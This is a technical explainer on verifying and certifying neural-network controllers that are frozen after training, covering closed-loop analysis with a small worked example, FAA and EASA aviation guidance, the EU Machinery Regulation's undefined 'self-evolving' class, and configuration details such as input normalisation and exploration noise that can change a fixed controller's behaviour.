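# Verifying machine-learned controllers that are fixed after training

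## What it means to fix a controller after training

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads a machine's sensors and sets its actuators. For example, it might measure a motor's speed and adjust the current, or measure an aircraft's pitch and move the elevator. Engineers have traditionally written the rule that turns measurements into commands themselves, but they can now also obtain it by machine learning, usually in a simulator. The controller is fixed if the learned rule stays unchanged once it is installed on the machine. Verifying a fixed controller means showing that it meets its stated requirements. The machine's owner then relies on that finding for years of operation.

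A learning controller, in contrast, keeps changing its learned parameters while it runs the machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws the same distinction between "learned AI" and "learning AI" in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Engineers also call fixed controllers frozen, locked or offline-trained.

### Controller, plant and closed loop

Control engineers call the machine or process under control, together with its surroundings, the plant. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial review, describe it by an equation that gives the plant's next state from its present state, the command and any disturbance. The policy is the learned rule inside the controller: a function from measurements, and possibly a target value, to a command. If f stands for the plant and π for the policy, then without disturbances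 the two combine into

next x = f(x, π(x)).

This combination is the closed loop. Each command changes the next measurement, and the next measurement determines the command after it.

A very small invented machine is enough to calculate with. Let x be its deviation from its set point, the value at which the operator wants to hold it, and let u be the command. One step later the deviation is

x' = 1.2x + 0.7u.

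The safety limit is |x| ≤ 1. With no control, u is 0 and the deviation grows by 20% a step. Starting at 0.5, it goes to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037, so it exceeds the limit on the fourth step.

The policy for this machine is a neural network with two neurons. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum, describe such networks as layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. (Below, "weights" covers the biases too, since training sets both.) The activation function here is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The network is

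u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = 0.5, the left neuron gives 0.5, the right one gives 0, and the command is −0.5. For x = −0.5, the left neuron gives 0, the right one gives 0.5, and the command is 0.5. So u equals −x everywhere, and the closed loop is x' = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, which halves the deviation at every step. Computing −x doesn't require a neural network, but this example has the kinks of a real one and is simple enough for a reader to check every number by hand.

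The halving comes from the policy and the plant together. Connecting the same network to a machine with a much stronger actuator, with 3 in place of 0.7, changes the loop to x' = −1.8x, so the deviation flips sign and grows by 80% each step. A network on its own is therefore neither safe nor unsafe, which is why *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) calls for closed-loop reasoning about the controller and environment as they evolve over time.

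### How a policy gets its weights

Training is a search for good weights. In reinforcement learning the search runs by trial and error. An engineer writes a reward, a number that is high when the plant behaves as wanted; for the example machine, minus the square of the deviation would do. The training program runs the policy, usually in simulation, and adds up the rewards, counting later ones somewhat less. Then it adjusts the weights and runs the policy again. For the most direct family of methods, Schoellig and colleagues write the adjustment as

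θ_new = θ_old − α · (estimated gradient of J).

Here θ stands for all the weights, J for the negative of the expected total reward (so lower is better), and α for the step size. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change raises J. The program can estimate the gradient from sampled runs alone, so these methods need no equation for the plant.

Training also involves trying commands that may turn out to be bad. In one worked example, Schoellig and colleagues train a policy to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. With a set probability, the training program picks a random push instead of the one that currently looks best, because otherwise it might never find a better one. Performance during training is erratic and sometimes gets worse for a while. This would be a hazard on a press or an aircraft, but in a simulator the only loss is computing time.

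Imitation learning starts from an expert, either a person or an existing controller. Engineers record pairs of situations and the expert's commands, then adjust the network's weights until it reproduces those commands. For the example machine, the records might be (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.2, 0.2). A common expert is a model predictive controller, which at every step solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future and applies the first command of the solution. This controller is slow and hard to fit on small hardware, whereas a network that imitates it computes each command quickly and in constant time.

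Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation necessarily produces a controller with guarantees. Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods lists the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a plant model as "none intrinsic". A controller trained by imitation can inherit guarantees if the expert has them. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) gives design conditions under which a network can be proved, before deployment, to inherit the safety and stability of the predictive controller it copies. The method requires bounds on how sharply the functions involved can change, and the paper demonstrates it in simulation.

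When training ends, weight updates, random exploration and reward calculation stop. The deployed controller may also omit parts of the system used in training. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) describes a robot arm whose policy trained in simulation alongside a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward from information available only in the simulator. The robot used the policy without the critic, and no parameters changed on real-world data, but its buffers of recent sensor features kept updating. A controller with fixed weights can therefore give different commands for the same measurement.

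According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the dominant practice for reinforcement-learning controllers is to train the policy in simulation and then run it on hardware without further training. But *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 training runs in which simulation-trained policies kept learning on real machines (a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car). A policy from such a run could still become a fixed controller if its engineers stopped the updates and examined the result before release, because a controller is fixed if its weights don't change in operation, regardless of where it was trained.

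The word "offline" does not reliably indicate that a controller is fixed after training, because it has several meanings. Schoellig and colleagues use "offline learning" for learning that is separate from operation, but "offline reinforcement learning" for learning from a recorded dataset with no new trials. Under the second usage, a policy that learned by trial and error in a simulator and never changed afterwards counts as a product of online learning. Agogino and colleagues call learning "offline" if it takes all training examples at once and "online" if it takes them one after another. They use "static model" for the property that matters in operation, which is that the model's parameters and architecture do not change after training or in service.

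### Verification, validation and testing

Verification means checking whether the controller meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements, and the models behind them, are right for the real use. For the example machine, we verify the controller by calculating that the loop x' = 0.5x never carries the deviation from inside the limit to outside it. To validate the model and the limit, we have to find out whether 1.2 and 0.7 describe the actual machine, and whether harm begins at a deviation of 1 and not at 0.8. If the model of the plant is wrong, even a correct proof does not establish that the actual machine meets its requirements.

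Testing serves both purposes. Engineers run the controller on chosen cases, in simulation or on the machine, and compare the outcome with the requirements. A test covers only the cases it includes. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a tool for proving properties of networks, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say that safety-critical uses require guarantees that testing alone cannot give. A proof can cover every state in a region, but it applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so it cannot replace tests on the machine itself.

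Machine-learning specialists use "validation" differently, which causes confusion in mixed teams. Their "validation data" are examples for tuning a model during development, as Agogino and colleagues explain, and the final evaluation uses separate "test data". A network can therefore do well on its validation data even if no one has validated any requirements.

### The argument for separation

One reason to keep training and operation apart is that verification treats a network's weights as constants. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which their tool breaks into four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, add 3. The tool can compute limits on the output because only x varies, over a known interval, while the 2, the 1 and the 3 stay fixed. If these constants changed during operation, the calculation would describe a function the controller no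 longer used. An engineer could try to prove something about every value the weights might take, but that is a much larger claim, and it requires a reliable limit on the values learning could produce.

Fixing a controller also makes it possible to check it and reject it. The procedure in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a candidate, checks it formally for stability, and, if the check fails, rejects it and returns to training. Because the check comes after training, it matters little how many bad policies training produced before one passed. Statistical evidence also requires a fixed controller. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) evaluates its vehicle-steering networks on 1,000 simulated runs for each of three cases. Because the network is the same in all of them, the runs together provide evidence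 about one controller.

That evidence also applies to copies of the controller. A thousand machines with the same weights have the same policy, so engineers need to examine it only once. If each machine kept learning from its own experience, the policies would soon differ from one another and from the one the engineers had examined. The FAA's roadmap states that for AI that learns in operation "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. Even with a fixed policy, the plants differ, since two machines from one production line vary in friction and sensor offset. Conclusions about the closed loop therefore apply only to machines that fall within the modelled variation.

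Fixing a controller also makes its faults reproducible. After an incident, investigators can feed the recorded measurements to the same network and obtain the same commands, if they also have anything the controller held in memory at the start. They can then test a repair on the sequence that went wrong. With a learning controller, they would also need a saved copy of the weights from the time of the incident, because later updates overwrite them.

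### Four conditions behind the persistence assumption

All of this evidence dates from before release, so using it afterwards requires the persistence assumption, which is that behaviour established at release continues in operation. Much of the evidence has a form that *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of verification researchers, calls assumption/guarantee, in which the system guarantees certain things if certain others hold. For a fixed controller, the finding would be that, with this policy, the requirement holds for every plant in a set F and every input in a set X. Constant weights ensure only part of what must hold for this guarantee to apply. The rest amounts to four conditions.

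The program that runs has to be the one that was verified, but engineers rarely install exactly what they trained. Agogino and colleagues describe how developers convert a trained network to run on the aircraft's own hardware, sometimes removing unused nodes and connections. They call for a separate check that the conversion has preserved performance. A proof about the original network does not cover a copy with a conversion error.

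If a policy has memory, such as the assembly robot's buffers, the present measurement alone does not determine the command, so the analysis must treat all the remembered values as part of x. The two-neuron network has no memory, which is one reason its loop fits in a single short equation.

The plant has to stay within what engineers modelled. Suppose the example machine's actuator weakens with wear until its gain falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The policy is unchanged, but the loop is now x' = 0.8x, so the deviation shrinks by a fifth each step instead of halving. Every measurement still lies between −1 and 1, so no single input looks odd. The FAA expects the initial assurance of a fixed system to account for the range of operating conditions over the product's whole life, so developers have to think of such changes early.

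Finally, the controller's inputs have to stay within the range that engineers examined. An unchanged plant can still produce unfamiliar measurements, for instance when an operator requests a larger movement than any they tested. The controller's own commands can also lead to unfamiliar measurements, because they help determine the plant's next state.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, uses that feedback to argue against frozen networks. He simulated an oscillator whose next state was 1.05x + 0.15x³ plus the command and some noise. A conventional controller stabilised it, and a small network learned a correction from 150 samples of gentle motion with an amplitude of 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term is about 1% of the linear one, so the network had almost no chance to learn it. Lippi then froze the network and required large movements.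 The system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.0044 for a network that kept learning in small, bounded steps.

Lippi's experiment shows that a frozen network is hazardous outside the range of its training data, in one simulated system whose designer had deliberately kept the difficult part out of training. Lippi draws the broader conclusion that static deployment is hazardous, which the experiment doesn't support. Releasing the controller for gentle motion only would have ruled out the failing runs. But the failure mechanism is real, and a frozen network cannot adapt to correct it. Continued learning was not a safe default in the same simulations either. When Lippi used large learning steps and removed the bound on them, the error rose to 19.3, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller with no network.

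## What aircraft and machinery rules say about fixed and learning controllers

Anyone certifying an aircraft or selling a machine with a learned policy needs to know early which class the controller belongs to, because the class affects what evidence an assessor will ask for. In US aviation, the class is usually easy to determine because the FAA has defined both learned and learning AI. European machinery law has a special class for safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the class includes a network that a manufacturer trained before sale and then kept fixed.

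### How an assessor applies the FAA's distinction

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods. It is not a regulation, and the agency expects to revise it. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, whose algorithm stays under the designer's direct control, from learning AI, whose algorithm adapts in the environment where it operates. The agency avoided the words "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an Internet connection.

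The two-neuron network from the previous section is clearly learned AI, but policies with memory are harder to classify. The assembly robot's weights never changed, but its buffers of recent sensor features did. It fits better with learned AI because its designers fixed the rule for updating the buffers. Mathematically, a learning controller also follows a fixed rule, its training algorithm, and its weights are just a large memory. It is therefore more useful for an assessor to check whether the evidence from before release covers every value that the changing quantities can take. That evidence can cover a buffer of ten measurements, since each measurement lies in a known range, but it usually can't cover ten thousand weights.

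A manufacturer might record data in service, retrain the policy at its own site and send out a new version. Under the roadmap, this is still learned AI, and each new version has to go through safety assurance. If the machine instead retrains itself overnight and starts each morning with weights that nobody has examined, an assessor should treat the controller as learning AI. The weights are constant during every shift, but the designer no longer controls which policy is running.

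### What follows from the class

The designer assures a learned AI system during design and validation. Once the FAA has accepted the system, monitoring in service becomes part of the aircraft's continued operational safety programme. That programme also handles operating conditions that drift outside the range the designer first considered, as it would for a conventional system. The FAA sees an opportunity for frequent updates because data from service can reveal deficiencies quickly, but a manufacturer can release new versions only as fast as it can assure them.

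For learning AI, the designer has to build assurance into the operating environment or the learning process. The FAA treats both approaches as research topics. It warns that a learning system may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information and become less safe than it was at the start. It also says new regulations may be necessary, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

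The example machine gives an idea of what assuring the learning itself would involve. Suppose the learning program may change only one number, the strength k of the response, so that the command is u = −kx. The closed loop is then

x' = (1.2 − 0.7k)x.

The deviation cannot grow as long as the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be between about 0.29 and 3.14. A designer who builds in hard limits of 0.3 and 3.1 can guarantee that a deviation inside the safety limit will stay inside it whatever the learning program does, even if k changes at every step. Nobody has to check each learned policy separately. The guarantee is easy to make here because only one number changes and the model of the plant is exact. Finding comparable limits for a network with thousands of weights is much harder.

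### Requirements that engineers cannot trace into the weights

The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI. These regulations require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable consequences. They don't prescribe how the system should work inside. The problem is in the more detailed guidance that engineers follow to show compliance.

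In conventional development, engineers derive requirements for the aircraft, then for each system, then for each item of software or hardware, and they check every level against the one above. This is called traceability. For the example machine, the top requirement might be to keep the deviation below 1, and a lower one might be that the command always opposes the deviation. The line of code u = −x would satisfy the lower requirement, and a reviewer can trace the line to it.

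The FAA concedes that with a learned policy, "those links are broken". The designer cannot derive requirements that describe the inside of a large network, because the network takes the place of the lower-level requirements. Engineers can still trace the software to the network's definition and show that it multiplies by the right weights in the right order, but they cannot trace individual weights to what the aircraft needs. Even a perfect code review would therefore not show whether the network is a good controller.

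The FAA concludes that existing guidance for software and complex hardware, including the verification methods in DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, is inadequate for learned AI. It also expects trouble with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and follow the consequences, because they may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour in advance. In its roadmap, the FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned item, more tests at system and aircraft level, and criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Fixing the weights makes this evidence usable but does not restore traceability.

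In the meantime, the FAA proposes in its roadmap to gain experience with functions whose failure would be minor before moving up to more hazardous ones. Aviation engineers assign each item one of five design assurance levels, which correspond to hazard classes from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect". For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA would accept a lower level even for systems that could cause a loss of control. Companies with current projects agree on the details with the FAA through project-specific issue papers.

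Progress since 2024 appears modest. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research that ended in September 2024, calls autonomous flight control a promising use but still describes uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

### European aviation guidance and the unfinished standard

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts applications by how people and machine share the work. Level 1 is assistance to a human, Level 2 is "human-AI teaming" and Level 3 is advanced automation. These levels don't separate fixed controllers from learning ones. Issue 2 of the agency's Concept Paper covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 to later guidance. Its worked cases include an automatic taxiing system. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive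 guidance, and intends to base formal rules on it. Until those rules exist, applicants can use the paper to prepare for approval, and EASA can refer to it in the documents for a particular certification project.

Both authorities want to rely on industry standards where they can. The main one for machine learning is a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. EUROCAE develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International is an engineering society. They formed their joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31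 December 2026, so an applicant in October 2026 has no published version to follow.

Many learned controllers may also need more than the first edition provides. The working group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, including a "gap analysis" of what ED-324 lacks in this area. This suggests that ED-324 alone will not settle how to assure a policy learned by trial and error. Fixing the policy after training doesn't close the gap, because the gap concerns how the policy was trained.

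EASA wants developers to show that the data sets for training and verification are correct, complete and representative, which is likely to be harder with reinforcement learning than with imitation learning. With imitation learning, an engineer can inspect the recorded pairs, such as (0.5, −0.5) for the example machine. In reinforcement learning, the data comes from the policy's own trials and doesn't include correct commands, so reviewers would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead.

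In its description of the working group, EUROCAE also calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic", whereas the FAA describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic. Each description can be right about a different stage. Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting weights and exploratory commands, so two training runs can produce different policies. After training, a fixed network without deliberate randomness gives the same commands for the same measurements and memory.

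### The Machinery Regulation and its special class

In the European Union, industrial machines come under a different law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes most road vehicles, as well as aeronautical products where the EU's aviation regulation already covers the relevant safety requirements.

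For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. For six higher-risk categories, an independent body must take part. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, four of these categories are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines in which the manufacturer has embedded a system of this kind.

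An assessor must therefore first ask whether the policy ensures a safety function. The regulation defines this as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose a learned policy moves a robot arm, and a conventional scanner stops the arm when someone comes near. The scanner and its logic ensure the safety function, so the learned policy does not put the machine in the special class. If a network instead decides from camera images whether a person is so close that the arm must stop, the network does ensure a safety function. Many learned controllers will fall outside the special class simply because they do not ensure a safety function.

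For the remaining ones, the assessor has to decide whether the behaviour is self-evolving. The regulation defines 38 terms, including "safety function" and "source code", but not "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells certification services, reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and legal experts.

### The disputed case: trained before sale, then fixed

On a narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it can keep changing after the manufacturer sells the machine, so a fixed network would not qualify. On a broad reading, a network qualifies because its behaviour came from machine learning, even if it stopped learning before the sale.

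Both sides can cite the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law and guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Recital 54 of the adoption text from the Council of the European Union explains that self-evolving safety systems are on the list because their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" may make harm more likely and more severe. A fixed network also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that is still learning. If these are the reasons for independent assessment, they apply to fixed networks too, which favours the broad reading.

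Recital 55 partly supports both readings. It limits the provisions on independent assessment to self-evolving systems that use machine learning, and excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Supporters of the narrow reading can point to the first condition of that exclusion, since a fixed network cannot learn on the machine. Supporters of the broad reading can answer that software must meet both conditions to be excluded. A fixed network arguably fails the second, because engineers programmed its training procedure rather than the function it learned.

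The wording of the category favours the narrow reading. It includes both "self-evolving behaviour" and "machine learning approaches", and the first phrase would be redundant if every product of machine learning were self-evolving. The general principles in the European Union's regulation also support this reading. They require the manufacturer to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, so the evolution they refer to takes place after the sale.

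The table shows what each reading means for software that ensures a safety function, in a machine that doesn't otherwise need an independent assessor.

| Software that ensures the safety function | Independent assessment on the narrow reading | Independent assessment on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written by engineers | No | No |
| Network fixed before sale | No | Yes |
| Fixed network that the manufacturer retrains and reissues | Probably not | Yes |
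| Network that changes its weights on the machine | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading is closer to the law's wording, but the broad one better fits its stated reasons. Intertek thinks the term covers far more than many technologists assume, though as a certification company it stands to gain business if authorities agree. A manufacturer that wrongly follows the broad reading pays for an assessment it didn't need, but if it wrongly follows the narrow one, it has sold machines without a compulsory assessment. It therefore makes sense to ask an assessment body which reading applies while the design can still change.

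The word "incapable" in recital 55 matters for a manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading. A network could start learning again if its training program is still on the machine but switched off. Leaving the training program out of the product makes the manufacturer's argument much stronger.

### Duties that apply on either reading

The regulation's general requirements apply to fixed and learning controllers alike. Under point 1.1.9 of Annex III, manufacturers have to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. For a learned policy, the critical data include the weights, even though a file of ten thousand numbers hardly fits the regulation's definition of source code as something humans can understand. The machine also has to identify the software it needs for safe operation and make that information easily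 accessible at all times. It has to collect evidence of any intervention in the software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. An inspector can use this record to check whether a controller has stayed fixed.

Under point 1.2.1, which covers control systems, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes changes during a learning phase. Learning is therefore legal if its results stay within safe limits, such as the range of 0.3 to 3.1 for k in the example machine. A controller with fixed weights cannot break this rule by learning, but an operator could still break it by changing a setting, such as a speed limit. The manufacturer must also enable a log of interventions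 and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, covering five years from each upload.

Control systems with self-evolving behaviour have further obligations if their design allows for varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Where software ensures a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data have to remain available for one year.
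- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

The dispute over the term also affects the design, because under the broad reading a fixed network that stops a robot arm may need storage for a year of its decisions as well as an independent assessment.

Machine builders commonly use functional-safety standards to show that a safety function is reliable enough. The general standard, IEC 61508, defines four integrity levels for safety functions, with stricter development methods at the higher levels. Like the aviation guidance, it relies on engineers being able to specify software and check it against the specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, distinguishes AI components that existing standards can handle, components that need additional methods, and components for which no adequate methods are known. The report offers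 guidance but contains no requirements to certify against. The TS 22440 series is meant to supply those requirements.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed for machinery

Until July 2026, machine builders also expected to deal directly with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the corresponding requirements have to come from the law covering the product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

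The European Commission has yet to add the requirements to Annex III, which it must do through delegated acts (detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislature). These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the subjects as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their products conform to the matching machinery requirements.

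The omnibus did not define self-evolving behaviour, but it made the lack of a definition matter more. The new AI requirements will cover systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and one condition for that status is that the product needs an independent conformity assessment. On the narrow reading of the Machinery Regulation, a fixed network that ensures a safety function does not trigger such an assessment. Unless the machine needs one for another reason, the new requirements would not apply to the network either. The omnibus also lists codes for the kinds of AI that assessment bodies may examine, with a separate code for systems that "learn from their environment". But these codes are for use under the AI Act, and a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator could arguably fall under that code even if it never changed after training.

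Whether the move weakens protection is disputed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, argues that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". The dates support this, because the same omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission finishes on time, the transfer itself will not reduce protection for machinery.

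The objection is that machine builders and workers now depend on rules that nobody has written yet. The change also came late. The UK Government notes in a memorandum for the Northern Ireland Assembly that the original omnibus proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's list of what the delegated acts must reflect also omits Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires the supplier of an AI model and the company that builds it into a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. A machine builder that buys a trained policy from a specialist firm would benefit from that duty, because it cannot verify a network without knowing how the supplier trained it and for which conditions. Unless the Commission adds a similar duty, the builder will have to secure this information in the purchase contract.

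## Listing and locking everything that determines the controller's behaviour

A machine builder that buys a trained policy may receive little more than a file of weights, which does not determine the controller's commands on its own. For the two-neuron network, the file would hold the input weights 1 and −1 and the output weights −1 and 1, leaving out the biases, which are zero. Engineers would still need to know how to arrange these numbers, which activation function to apply, what unit the deviation is given in and how large a command the actuator accepts. Agogino and colleagues therefore count the routines that process a model's inputs and outputs as part of the learned component, so these routines must also be fixed when the controller is fixed.

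Engineers first list everything that can alter a command and lock each item in the state it will have in operation. They then choose one set of weights in that configuration, and only afterwards collect the evidence for release. If they choose the weights before locking the configuration, they may release a controller they never examined.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

The example machine halves its deviation at every step. Each row of the table changes one item and keeps all four weights.

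| Item | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network structure | The program reads the two output weights in reverse order | u = x, so x' = 1.9x and the deviation nearly doubles each step |
| Input scaling | A wrong unit divides the measurement by 4 | x' = 1.025x, so the deviation slowly grows |
| Input filter | The network receives the average of the last two measurements | The command now depends on the previous measurement as well |
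| Command limit | The limit on commands drops to ±0.25 | A deviation of 1 goes to 1.025, beyond the safety limit |
| Lookup table | An actuator table multiplies the command by 3.5 | x' = −1.25x, so the deviation flips sign and grows |
| Software library | A new default lets ReLU pass a tenth of each negative input | u = −1.1x, so x' = 0.43x |

The library change makes this machine settle faster. It still invalidates the evidence, because everything the engineers calculated was about x' = 0.5x. (Libraries and compilers also affect rounding and timing, which engineers check on the installed program.)

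The list must include any low-level controller as well as the learned policy. Many policies output a target, and a conventional low-level controller works out the force needed to reach it. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) points out that a robot's usual observations do not identify which low-level controller is active. If a technician retunes that controller, the closed loop changes, but the policy cannot detect the change from any single measurement.

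### Running averages that keep running

Measurements come in different units, so engineers usually rescale each one before it enters the network. A common method subtracts the measurement's average and divides by its standard deviation, estimating both during training. In the version that *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, the updates at step t are

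μ_new = μ_old + (o − μ_old) / t

σ²_new = σ²_old + ((o − μ_old)² − σ²_old) / t

where o is the measurement, μ its running mean and σ² its running variance. The network's input is then (o − μ)/σ, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks this step among the most influential implementation details: the same training algorithm can produce qualitatively different policies with and without it.

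The averages are not weights, so an engineer can freeze every weight and leave them running. Suppose training on the example machine ended after a million steps with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The loop is

x' = (1.2 − 0.7/σ)x,

which gives the familiar 0.5x. In service the machine runs quietly, with deviations close to zero, and every quiet step makes σ a little smaller. Once σ falls below about 0.32, the factor in brackets drops below −1, and the next disturbance grows instead of dying out. At 100 steps a second, this takes about 25 hours. Until then the machine has run perfectly, and a comparison of the weights would find no difference.

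Popular training software makes it easy to change or lose the averages used to normalise a controller's inputs. Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning, updates the averages at every step by default, so engineers have to switch the updates off for evaluation. If they create the normalising routine afresh, it starts without the averages from training. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, from the documentation of the widely used training library Stable-Baselines3, describes a separate switch for updating the averages and separate functions for saving and loading them. According to Tessl's *training utilities*, a third-party copy of that library's documentation, the routine that saves the policy at regular intervals leaves the averages out unless the engineer asks for them. A controller restored without them has the correct weights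 but receives incorrectly normalised inputs.

Freezing the averages too early can also reduce performance. *SimBa* (2024) compared several normalisation methods on simulated control tasks, and fixing the averages after the first 5,000 samples gave slightly worse results than updating them throughout training. It therefore makes sense to keep updating them until training ends, then freeze them with the weights. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly takes the mean and variance from an already trained policy and keeps them constant from then on.

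A fleet adds a difficulty because its machines' sensors have different offsets. *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that a single shared mean and variance fails when the training environments differ. A manufacturer could instead measure the averages on each machine during commissioning and then freeze them. Each machine would then have a slightly different controller, so the evidence would have to cover the whole permitted range of averages. For the example machine with μ = 0, any constant σ between 0.32 and 3.5 keeps the deviation from growing.

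### Exploration noise and training modes

During training, many policies explore by adding random noise to their commands. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes switching this noise off after training as common practice. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) say this is because real applications often require a deterministic policy for reliability, safety and traceability.

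The policy without noise is a different controller from the one scored in training, and it usually performs better. On the example machine, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the command keeps the deviation moving by about 0.24 around zero, and without noise the deviation settles. But small random vibrations from the noise may also keep a valve from sticking, and a policy trained with them may never have learned to push hard enough to free the valve. A policy that chooses between two commands with probabilities of 51% and 49% changes even more, since without randomness it always picks the first.

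The 2024 paper gives an upper bound on how much performance can change when the noise is removed. The bound holds only under regularity conditions, roughly that small changes in the weights or commands have small effects on performance. Montenegro and colleagues extend the analysis to problems with constraints, such as a limit on expected wear. They find that removing the noise can change both performance and the constrained quantity, and that larger noise leads to larger differences. A policy that met its limit in training could therefore exceed it after release, so engineers have to measure both again without noise.

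Two common network components also behave differently in training and operation. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one neuron. If it stays on in the example network and removes the left neuron at x = 0.9, the command is 0 and the deviation goes to 1.08. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network, using the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. A running controller handles one measurement at a time, so if it were left in training mode, the batch mean would equal the value itself and the result would be zero whatever the measurement.

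In a forum post, *Batch Norm Running Mean and Average Included in*, a user of the PyTorch library describes a network that scored lower in evaluation mode because the stored averages lagged behind its latest weights. This is one person's report, but the problem is easy to check for, so engineers should measure every score they rely on in the mode that the machine will use.

### Choosing one checkpoint

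A training run produces many candidates. The program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals, and the last is not always the best. Teams also repeat whole runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random generator. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, a paper on controlling quadrotor drones, describe it as common to train with numerous seeds and "cherry-pick the best final policy". (Their own first training stage did not need this, as all 1,000 runs converged from the same seed.)

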